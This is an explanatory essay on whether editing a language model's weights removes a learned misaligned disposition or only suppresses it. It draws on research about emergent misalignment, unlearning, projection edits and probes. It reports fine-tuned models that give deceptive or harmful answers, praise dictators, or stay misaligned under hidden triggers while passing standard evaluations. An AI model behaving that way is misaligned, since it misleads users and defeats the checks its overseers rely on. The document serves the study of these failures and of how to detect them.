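# Whether editing a model's weights removes a learned disposition or only suppresses its expression

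## How a model's weights produce behaviour and how they are edited

A large language model reads text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using billions of numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. Developers can change the model's behaviour by changing its weights, either by training it further on a smaller body of text (fine-tuning) or by doing arithmetic on the weights directly.

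Suppose researchers fine-tune a chat model on several thousand pieces of bad medical advice, and it then gives harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Someone edits its weights and asks the questions again, and the answers are much better. A disposition is a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions arise. The edit may have removed the model's disposition to give bad answers by taking out whatever produced them. Or it may have only suppressed the disposition by blocking the usual route to those answers, so that an unusual prompt or a little more training would bring them back. A better score on the same questions doesn't show which of these happened.

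### Emergent misalignment

Bad advice that spreads in this way is a case of emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without being asked to and without warning the user. In an example of such data from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address, and the completed code checks the address against a pattern loose enough to accept a lookalike domain. After this training, the models praised dictators and recommended crimes, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses to eight selected questions, but 6% of responses to a set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed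 in advance.

As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code nearly identical but changed the request, so that the user wanted insecure examples for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the resulting models still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests.

That control was not as free of misalignment as it first appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* elicited some broad misalignment from the educational models with a one-line system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test questions included cues from the educational training prompts. So a model had passed the standard questions but still had the disposition, which appeared under conditions nobody had tested.

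Insecure code is a weak trigger of misalignment in most open models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it with both random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, both of which have more than 200 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the 14-billion-parameter chat model that Nadaf studied, the ordering reversed, with the educational version producing more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0%) than insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

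Fine-tuning on bad advice can make a small model give misaligned answers to questions outside the training domain. Turner and colleagues released three datasets of bad advice in 2025, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. The medical set has 7,049 examples and a matched set of good advice as its control. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) notes that the other two have no matched control. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set and asked it 168 questions from outside the training domain, eight times each. A second language model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The share of answers that were coherent but badly misaligned was 26.8% for medicine, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. Researchers call a model that they have deliberately made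 misaligned in order to study it a model organism.

### How weights turn into an answer

Inside a transformer, the architecture of all these models, each token position carries a running vector called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct it has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers. It begins as the token's embedding, a vector from a lookup table. Each layer then adds to it twice. The attention part, made up of several heads that work in parallel, brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. If x is the stream as it enters a layer, then

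x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard account of this structure. A component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another and adding the product to the stream. The writer matrices are the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. If an early layer has the intermediate result z and the writer matrix W_O, it adds W_O z to the stream. A later layer that reads with the matrix W_I then receives W_I W_O z among its inputs, as if the single matrix W_I W_O connected the two layers. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative, which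 a few components seem to do.

Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can replace one and leave the rest unchanged. Haseeb and Tahir did this in their model organisms during generation, replacing the outputs of five of the 576 attention heads with those of the same heads in the original model. This left every fine-tuned weight in place. Misaligned answers from the finance model fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, over 144 answers to nine prompts, while replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers left the average at 55.3%. The medical model changed less, from 38.9% to 22.9%. The finance effect is large, but nine prompts is a small sample.

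Although layer outputs are added to the stream, the model as a whole is not linear. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, and both attention and MLP apply nonlinear functions between reading and writing. Multiplying matrices is therefore not enough to work out how changing an early writer matrix will affect the final answer, and one has to run the model to find out.

### Fine-tuning as an update

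Whatever fine-tuning does to a matrix, the result is the old weights plus a difference:

W = W₀ + ΔW

Here W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning and ΔW is the update. In full fine-tuning ΔW can be any matrix of the right shape. Most of the model organisms above come from a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes W₀ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

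ΔW = sBA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. The scale s is fixed; in the original version it is α/r, where α is a constant. For a square matrix of width 5,120 and a rank of 32, A and B together contain about 328,000 numbers, compared with 26 million in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, where the full rank is as high as 12,288.

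For any input z, the low-rank adapter's contribution sBAz is a linear combination of the r columns of B. An adapter on a writer matrix can therefore change the stream in at most r independent directions at that layer, and anyone with the adapter file can compute them.

Developers can also undo the update by subtracting sBA from the merged weights, which restores the original model's weights, W₀. This would be an easy way to remove a learned disposition, but it usually isn't workable because the same update contains changes the developer wants to keep, the original weights aren't available, or the unwanted tendency dates from an earlier stage of training.

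The size of ΔW is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, different settings of the weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer and making the matching swap in the next layer changes many weights but leaves every output the same.

### Ways of changing the weights afterwards

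The most familiar way to correct a model's behaviour is to train it further on good examples. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce error on the training text, then adds a second update to the first. The second update doesn't have to reverse the first, because any change to the weights that makes the model do well on the new examples is enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models could then appear aligned on the usual questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt asked for the reply as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

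A second method needs no new training on good examples. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat the whole update as a vector τ, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and add it to a model with a chosen multiplier:

θ_new = θ + λτ

A positive λ strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and a negative λ works against it. Applying λ = −1 to the fine-tuned model is the subtraction described above. Applying a negative λ to the original model moves it further from the fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its output was toxic, then subtracted that update from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither number. Training the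 model directly to make toxic comments less likely reduced toxic output to zero but raised perplexity above ten billion. That model no longer produced usable language, which measuring only toxicity would have missed.

A LoRA update, sBA, is exactly the difference in weights, so it can be used directly in the same arithmetic, though *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites evidence that adapters combine less well than fully fine-tuned models. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) proves that, for two-class tasks, subtraction can unlearn one task while preserving others that are unrelated to it or contradict it. Reckless medical advice and general recklessness are hard to call unrelated, so this guarantee is of little use here.

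Task arithmetic moves the weights along an entire update. The projection edit is narrower and deletes a single direction from what a matrix can write. Let u be a vector of length one in the residual stream. The edit is

W ← (I − uuᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and uuᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along u. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, introduced it as a permanent version of something they had been doing while the model ran, namely subtracting the u-component from the activations. Two lines show why the versions agree. Write y = Wz for what the unedited matrix would have written. The edited one writes

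(I − uuᵀ)Wz = Wz − u(uᵀWz)

= y − u(uᵀy)

and the second line is the run-time operation. With y = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), for example, uᵀy is 2, and the edited matrix writes (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the same argument and add a dial: W − a·uuᵀW weakens the direction for a between 0 and 1, and a plus sign in place of the minus amplifies it.

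This equality holds for one matrix at a time. To keep u out of the stream altogether, an editor has to edit everything that writes to it. Arditi and colleagues list the attention and MLP output matrices of every layer, the token and positional embeddings, and any output biases. If even one is left unedited, the direction can come back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects a direction out at all 80 layers of a model because later layers would otherwise write it back in. This reduced the unwanted response mode from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, while deleting a random direction made almost no difference.

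The edit (I − uuᵀ)W removes the direction u from the matrix's output, while W(I − uuᵀ) removes it from its input. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of such edits. An editor can also project only the weight change ΔW and leave the original weights W₀ intact, which preserves any use the original model made of u.

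### Finding a direction to delete

The projection edit needs a u, and the usual way to get one is to compare averages. Collect inputs that bring out the behaviour and inputs that don't, run the model on both, and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position. The direction is the difference of means,

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

and dividing v by its length gives u. The product uᵀx then says how far a new activation x lies along the direction. Used this way, u is a linear probe: a simple function that reads a property off a model's activations. The number it returns is the readout. One can also train a linear classifier on the two groups and take its weights as the direction.

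The two methods can find different directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* compares the difference of means with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, and estimates each direction separately on two halves of the data. Both methods separated unseen examples about equally well, but the two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle), while the two ridge directions had a similarity of only 0.29. A probe can therefore classify examples well without showing which direction an editor should delete.

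Averages also reflect every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. Haseeb and Tahir built their misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and they warn that it may partly encode style or content. The calculation also doesn't use the weights. It produces 5,120 numbers that describe where activations differ, and the projection edit applies them to matrices of 26 million numbers or more, assuming that the same direction is the right one to remove from the weights.

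## What it would mean to remove a disposition

A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. An exact description of a disposition names the conditions that trigger it and the behaviour that follows, which philosophers call its stimulus and its manifestation. For the glass, the stimulus is a blow and the manifestation is breaking. For a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, they are an ordinary question from a user and a harmful or deceptive answer.

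The obvious way to connect the two is a conditional sentence. Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives it in roughly this form:

x is disposed to M when C if and only if x would M if C were the case

Here C is the stimulus and M the manifestation. If the analysis is right, checking an edit is easy in principle, because a model that gives no harmful answers when asked the questions no longer has the disposition. Many philosophers reject the analysis, however, because of counterexamples in which an object has a disposition that the test doesn't reveal. Schlosser discusses these in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*.

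### Finks, masks and antidotes

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. A machine called the electro-fink monitors a live wire and makes it dead as soon as a conductor touches it. Until then the wire is live, so it is disposed to conduct current when a conductor touches it, yet no current would flow if one did. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, remarks that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same. He calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as anyone tested it. In his own example, a sorcerer will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment someone strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is as fragile as they are. The lack of a disposition can also be finkish, as when a blow would make a sturdy object fragile just in time for it to break.

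The packed glass example comes from Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992). When a glass cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. A support packed inside the cup prevents the deformation, so the cup survives the blow. The cup is still fragile, but the packing "masks" its fragility, as Johnston puts it. Bird, in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), calls this kind of interference an "antidote", because arsenic is still a poison even when someone who has taken the antidote swallows it and lives.

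Bird distinguishes finks from masks or antidotes by where they interfere. A disposition works through its causal basis, the properties of the object that help bring about the manifestation, together with suitable surrounding conditions. A fink removes the basis, whereas a mask or antidote leaves it in place and disturbs the conditions.

Lewis tried to repair the conditional analysis by including the disposition's basis in it. On his version, slightly simplified, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. This gives the right answer for the wire and the sorcerer's glass. Bird objects that it fails for antidotes, because a poison keeps its basis throughout even when an antidote stops it from killing. Even if the definition is incomplete, it shifts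 the question from what an object does under test to what it contains, which is the more useful question to ask about an edited model.

### Packed or annealed

Glassblowers anneal a newly made joint, which makes it less fragile by changing the glass itself. Packing the joint protects it but leaves the glass just as fragile.

A filter that withholds a model's harmful answers is a plain case of packing, because removing the filter restores the old model. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built two less obvious cases to test evaluations of unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something. Both start from a small language model that has learned some invented facts. In the first, a fixed penalty of 10 lowers the score of every token that belongs to a forbidden answer. This resembles packing, because the model still computes the answer and the penalty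 keeps it from appearing. In the second, a router checks each input for the name of a fact's subject and sends any input that contains one to a copy of the model from before it learned the facts. This is closer to the electro-fink, because the stimulus itself switches out the part that has the knowledge.

Weight edits are harder to classify because they become part of the model. Johnston defines a mask as something extrinsic to the object. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, a paper about rule-following, Handfield and Bird deny that an agent has a masked disposition when some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to that agent. By that reasoning, a model with a block built into its weights has lost the disposition, even if the mechanism behind the block is intact. Other philosophers disagree, and Lewis's analysis allows an object to have opposite dispositions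 at the same time, with one property that would make it break and another that would prevent it from breaking.

For a developer, the practical concern is whether the causal basis of a behaviour is still in the model after an edit, since a small further change to the weights could then bring the behaviour back. An edit suppresses a disposition if the behaviour no longer appears under ordinary conditions but can easily return because what produces it is still there. An edit removes the disposition if it leaves the model no closer to the behaviour than a comparable model that never acquired it.

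Removing one basis for a disposition may not remove the disposition. Lewis describes a glass that, when struck, would lose one basis for its fragility, immediately gain another, and break anyway. Similarly, an edit can delete one route to misaligned answers but leave a second, as when later layers write a deleted direction back into the residual stream.

### Dispositions, facts and capabilities

Most research on unlearning deals with stored facts, for which removal has an exact definition. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, treated as a random variable, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method U has removed the fact if and only if

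I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Zero means that if the true answer had been the other year, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess from the rest of the training data.

There is no natural choice of Y for a disposition. Y could record whether the fine-tuning data contained good or bad advice, but then any remaining trace of the training would count as a failure of the edit, even a harmless change in writing style.

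A disposition also differs from a capability, which is what a model can do when asked. A model may be able to write insecure code for a security course without any tendency to slip it into a customer's program. It may keep the capability after a successful edit, and the developer may well want it to. Experiments on forgetting facts are therefore relevant to dispositions only by analogy.

### Four criteria for removal

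A developer who claims to have removed a disposition could mean any of four things:

- The behaviour is absent on the evaluation set.
- The behaviour is absent under every condition, including any special trigger.
- The edited model matches one trained without the relevant data.
- Bringing the behaviour back costs as much as teaching it to a model that never had it.

A disposition's absence on the evaluation set is too weak a criterion for removal, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with Python-string prompts. Adding more questions helps but doesn't solve the problem. Yang and Yeung ran a full set of output-only tests, including paraphrased questions, on their penalised model. It passed all of them in 12 of 45 experimental settings, even though its knowledge of the facts was intact.

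Requiring absence under every condition would deal with hidden triggers, but Bird gives a reason to think nobody could check that the requirement was met. Poisons work in many different ways, so a complete list of antidotes would require detailed knowledge of every mechanism. Listing every prompt that gets round a block would be difficult for the same reason. Deeb and Roger mention an unlearning method, RMU, that held up well against many automated attacks, but other researchers later broke it with handwritten ones.

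Yang and Yeung's router shows the limits of testing with a finite set of questions. It answers every question about the forgotten facts using a model that never learned them. Their screening test still rejected the router in 35 of 45 settings and passed it in the other 10. The rejections occurred because the router answered questions about other unfamiliar facts using a second model, whose predictions had drifted slightly during training.

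Requiring that an edited model never produce the behavior is also too strict. A chat model that was never trained on the bad advice may still make deceptive medical claims when a user asks it to write a quack's lines for a play. It would fail this requirement even though it has no learned disposition to remove. It would be fairer to compare the edited model's behavior with that of a model never trained on the advice, which someone would have to build.

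### Comparison with a retrained model

Yang and Yeung built a reference model for each of their 45 settings, which combine nine small open models (360 million to 1.7 billion parameters) with five random seeds. They trained each base model further on text containing eight invented facts, four to forget later and four to keep, and call the result the injected model. The reference model went through the same training stream without the four facts to be forgotten. They included the four facts to keep because otherwise an experimenter could succeed just by going back to the base model.

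They started from the injected model and compared two families of methods, which they call restoration and suppression. Restoration methods try to return the model to its earlier state on the forgotten facts while preserving the rest. One is the task arithmetic described above, which subtracts the update learned from the forgotten facts. Another, KL reversion, trains the model to reproduce the base model's predictions on those facts and the injected model's predictions on the others. Suppression methods directly lower the probability of the unwanted answers. These are gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse, and negative preference optimisation, a gentler variant, both combined with training on the facts to keep.

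To measure how far each result was from the reference model, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the answers:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t)/Q(t)]

P(t) is the probability the edited model gives to token t, Q(t) is the probability the reference model gives it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. At matched levels of forgetting, the restoration methods had divergences of about 2 to 4 from the reference model and the suppression methods about 5 to 7, even after a search over 32 configurations. The suppression methods overshot, making the forgotten answers much less likely than the reference model does and the retained answers much more likely.

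The ordering was the same on TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark that uses fictitious facts and has an official retrained model. The distances there were about 0.1 for restoration and 0.7 to 1.2 for suppression.

These numbers are weaker support for restoration than they appear, because the distance covers only wordings that the models had seen in training. When Yang and Yeung tested new paraphrases, edited models that were adequate by this measure still had a loss on the forgotten facts 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them, a factor of about 17 in probability. Methods that train on a loss, including the restoration method KL reversion, tended to suppress only the phrasings they had trained on, and 77 to 87% of the resulting models failed the paraphrase test. Subtracting the update carried over better to new phrasings but damaged the model's knowledge of facts it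 was supposed to keep. So closeness to a retrained model is evidence of removal only if the comparison includes questions that were not used in the edit.

Retraining isn't exact either. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference from scratch, its losses on individual facts shifted, typically by up to 0.93 nats and in the noisiest model family by up to 2.92. An edited model can't be expected to match a reference more closely than two references match each other. The fixed pass marks they first adopted were also unreasonable, because the reference model itself met all of them in only 1 of 45 settings. With pass marks set relative to the reference and its noise, 38 of 820 edited models passed, 29 of them from the noisiest family. That is a low success rate for four invented facts in small models, and a disposition that affects answers on many subjects may be harder to remove.

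For the model organisms in this field, a reference model is at least practical to obtain. The original chat model could serve, but for the medical data, a model fine-tuned on the matched set of good advice is better because it also reflects the incidental effects of training on medical text. For a tendency that arose in pretraining, obtaining a reference would require filtering the original data and retraining, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical.

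### When the tendency was there before

The choice of reference matters most if fine-tuning created nothing new. Nadaf argues that the misaligned persona was already in the chat model and that training on bad advice drew on it. If so, the model could already portray this character, and fine-tuning made it the default. "Removing the persona" could then mean either restoring the old default, so that the model again answers plain questions honestly, or deleting the model's capacity to represent the persona.

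These edits target different dispositions because the stimuli differ. Fine-tuning added the disposition to give deceptive advice in reply to a plain question, but the model was already disposed to give it when a user asked for a swindler's part in a story. Under the definition used here, restoring the old default counts as removing the first disposition, even if the model still represents the persona, because the original chat model represents it too. Deleting the capacity would go further than restoring the original model's behaviour, and could reduce the model's ability to write fiction or recognise fraud.

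TOFU has a version of this problem. Its facts follow a style that a model can partly infer from the facts it keeps, so the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts is only about 0.5 to 2, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions. All 16 edited models failed a test for complete ignorance in every run. The retrained model doesn't meet that standard either, and much the same is true of a chat model trained on text about swindlers.

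A developer may still have reason to want the persona deleted. If fine-tuning can still draw on the persona, a model restored to its old default is as easy to corrupt as it was the first time, because the edit removed only what the earlier fine-tuning had added.

### Removal as a matter of cost

The criterion based on recovery cost makes removal a matter of degree. Let C(M) be the amount of training needed to bring model M to a chosen rate of misaligned answers, with the data and settings held fixed. The quantity of interest is the ratio

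r = C(edited model) / C(reference model)

Suppose the edited model relearns the behaviour in 20 training steps and a model that never had the disposition needs 200. The ratio r is then 0.1, and much of what produced the behaviour was probably still in place after the edit. After complete removal, r should be about 1. Values in between suggest partial removal. Yang and Yeung found some support for a continuum between the two when they blended the weights of the injected and reference models. The blend passed their paraphrase test more often as the reference model's share increased.

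The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graded account of dispositions by Manley and Wasserman. They observe that one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no conditional can't express. Their account instead uses the proportion of triggering situations in which the object would respond. For a model, this would be the share of prompts that bring out bad answers. A suppressed disposition may appear on almost no prompts and still return after very little training, so this share isn't a reliable measure of how much training it would take to recover the disposition.

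The return of a behaviour after retraining does not by itself show that the disposition survived the edit, because training can put almost any behaviour into almost any model. Lewis's finkish lack raises the same difficulty, since the test can create the disposition it is meant to detect. Deeb and Roger similarly criticise earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline. The ratio avoids this problem because the reference model receives the same training and shows how much of the behaviour that training would have created anyway.

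For facts, researchers can partly avoid the need for a reference model by retraining the edited model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that the retraining could not have taught. Deeb and Roger used this method to recover 88% of a model's earlier accuracy. It carries over poorly to emergent misalignment, because the effects of retraining could spread to the test questions even in a model that has never been misaligned. A comparison with such a model is therefore still necessary.

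The ratio also depends on the method used to recover the behaviour. Deeb and Roger point out that some editing methods are designed to make a model slow or difficult to fine-tune. These could raise r to 1 or above without changing the causal basis of the behaviour. A low ratio is therefore good evidence of suppression, but a high ratio supports removal only to the extent that the recovery attempt was capable.

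## What a probe reading does and does not show

Running a probe before and after an edit takes far less compute than measuring recovery cost, which requires retraining both the edited model and a reference model. But the probe readings don't show whether the edit removed the disposition, because the probe and the model's later layers compute different functions of the same activations. The disposition may remain even if the probe detected misalignment before the edit and detects none afterwards, and the edit may have worked even if the reading hasn't changed.

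### Two functions of the same activations

Let h be the residual stream at one layer and token position and u the probe's direction, so that the readout is

r = ⟨h, u⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Suppose that the later layers also respond to h along a single direction, w, and that the model gives a misaligned answer whenever

b = ⟨h, w⟩

is positive. With u = (1, 0), here are four cases in two dimensions:

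| Change | h | w | r | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2.0 |
| Move h at right angles to u | (2, −2.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | −0.8 |
| Change the later reader | (2, 1) | (−0.4, 0.2) | 2 | −0.6 |
| Delete u from h | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |

Splitting h into its part along u, which is ru, and the remainder h⊥ shows why r and b can change separately:

b = r⟨u, w⟩ + ⟨h⊥, w⟩

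For the original h, this is 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0. Of the terms in the formula, the probe measures only r. In a stream with 5,120 entries, the readout fixes one dimension and leaves the other 5,119 free.

Moving h to (2, −2.5) corresponds to editing a writer matrix with an update that adds nothing along u (uᵀΔW = 0). Changing w corresponds to editing a matrix that reads the stream at a later layer. Both edits stop the misaligned answer, but the probe still returns 2. The projection edit deletes u, which takes the readout to zero but lowers b by only r⟨u, w⟩ = 1.2, so the misaligned answer persists. If w had been (0, 1), deleting u would not have changed b.

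The probe's position also matters, because the residual stream at layer 20, for example, depends only on the text and the weights up to that layer. If someone edits layer 30 and runs the same text through the model, a probe at layer 20 gives the same reading as before, however much the model's answer changes. The reading can differ only if the probe is run on a new answer written by the edited model, and the difference then comes from the change in wording.

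A reading can also change when neither the information nor the behaviour has. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. If a layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix G, and the rest of the network starts by multiplying by G⁻¹, the network computes the same function as before. In the example, if G swaps the two coordinates, h becomes (1, 2), the later reader becomes (0.8, 0.6), and b is still 2.0, but the old probe returns 1. A probe fitted to the new activations would use (0, 1) and return 2. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce a clean swap, but it can shift a representation partway, so a lower reading may only mean that the old probe no longer fits the activations.

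### The size of a change

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* that measuring how far the activations moved, instead of relying on one direction, doesn't determine the effect either. They compare a question with a reworded version of it. The rewording displaces the stream by δ at one layer and by δ′ at a later one, and the gain is the length of δ′ divided by the length of δ. Part of δ′ lies along δ, and the rest is perpendicular to it. Reversing the perpendicular part leaves the length of δ′ and the gain unchanged, but can change the sign of that part's contribution to any linear function of the activations.

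Let δ be (1, 0) in the example, and let δ′ be either (1, 1) or (1, −1). Both choices of δ′ have length 1.41 and gain 1.41, and both change the probe reading by 1. With w = (0.6, 0.8), (1, 1) raises b by 1.4 and (1, −1) lowers it by 0.2.

The proposition shows what is possible, as its authors say, and they also tested whether direction matters in practice. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, answered correctly in the original wording but incorrectly when reworded. Shifting the output of one attention layer along the difference between the original question and the reworded one repaired 13 of 27 errors, while 108 shifts of the same size in random directions repaired none. The result covers only that layer, which they chose with a new rule after an earlier one had shown no clear benefit, though they fixed the new rule before running it on new questions.

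The same experiments show the limits of treating behaviour as linear. In a real model, the closest equivalent to w is the gradient of a score for the answer, which gives the effect of a small change in h. The researchers used the gradient at the middle layer to predict which rewordings would cause errors, and it ranked a failing rewording above a harmless one about 68% of the time. Predictions based on the model's original lead for the correct answer, which doesn't use the gradient, did so 87% of the time. The formula b = ⟨h, w⟩ is enough to prove that a readout doesn't determine behaviour, but it predicts a particular model's behaviour poorly.

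### Decoding and encoding directions

Even if a probe classifies perfectly, its direction may include components that carry none of the signal it detects. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why for recordings of brain activity. Suppose one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, though it picks up none of the signal. Deleting a probe's direction from a model's weights could therefore remove something other than the learned disposition.

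The decoding direction is the best direction for reading a property off the activations, while the encoding direction is the one along which the activations vary with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) makes the same distinction between probes, calling a map from activations to a property a decoding probe and a map from the property to activations an encoding probe.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups of recordings have averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel, by v = (3, 0). Within each group, the first channel has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so it puts twice as much weight on the second channel, whose average is the same in both groups. Adding twice the second channel to the first leaves the gap between the groups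 at 3 but reduces the variance within each group from 1.02 to 0.42, because the noise in the two channels partly cancels.

Multiplying the decoding direction by the covariance of the activations gives the encoding direction. For groups of equal size, the overall covariance Σ_h is the covariance within the groups, Σ, plus ¼vvᵀ. The best classifier is u = Σ⁻¹v, up to a change in length, so

Σ_h u = (Σ + ¼vvᵀ)Σ⁻¹v

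= (1 + ¼vᵀΣ⁻¹v) v

This is a multiple of v, the difference of means. In the example, Σ_h has rows (3.27, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.15). Multiplying it by (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0), which lies along the first channel.

Language models show the same gap between a probe's weights and its encoding direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their median cosine similarity was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, while the encoding direction and the difference of means had a similarity of 0.99. The weights also depended more on which questions the probe was trained on than the encoding direction did. The ridge probes described earlier, which were fitted to two halves of a dataset, were unstable in the same way.

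A probe's classification accuracy isn't enough to determine which kind of direction it has found. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of errors on medical questions, probe weights and contrastive vectors pointed in clearly different directions but sorted errors into three types about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%. A random control scored 34.6%.

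### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. If the probe's decoding direction has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the encoding direction, adding a vector of length one along the decoding direction moves the activations only 0.05 along the encoding direction. The probe's readout changes by the full amount, but a later layer that responds to the encoding direction receives only a twentieth of the change.

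*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small transformers that predict labels in an artificial game. Most sequences follow a simple threshold rule, but some follow a more complex one. The model has to use its prediction errors to work out which rule applies. Probes measured how strongly the evidence favoured the complex rule. The researchers then pushed the residual stream along different directions and recorded when the model's predictions shifted to that rule.

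Pushing along the probes' directions, which had cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.06 with the encoding directions, changed nothing. Pushing along the encoding directions shifted the timing, and larger pushes shifted it more. Random pushes of the same length did not shift it. However, no direction met the criterion set in advance, which was a shift of at least one step when the push moved the readout by 1 nat (a unit of log-probability).

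The researchers set each push by how far it moved the readout, so the pushes they compared differed in length. Because the cosine between the encoding and probe directions is 0.03 to 0.06, an encoding push must be 17 to 33 times as long as a probe push to move the readout equally far. Their strongest probe push, of 32 nats, was about as long as an encoding push of 1 to 2 nats. The experiment clearly shows that a readout can move a long way without any change in behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that an encoding push changes behaviour more than a probe push of the same length.

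Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison. They built a range of directions proportional to

(Σ + λI)⁻¹v

A small λ gives a direction close to the best classifier, and a large λ gives the difference of means. The push along each direction was scaled to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but most or all of this advantage disappeared when matching texts were used for probing and steering.

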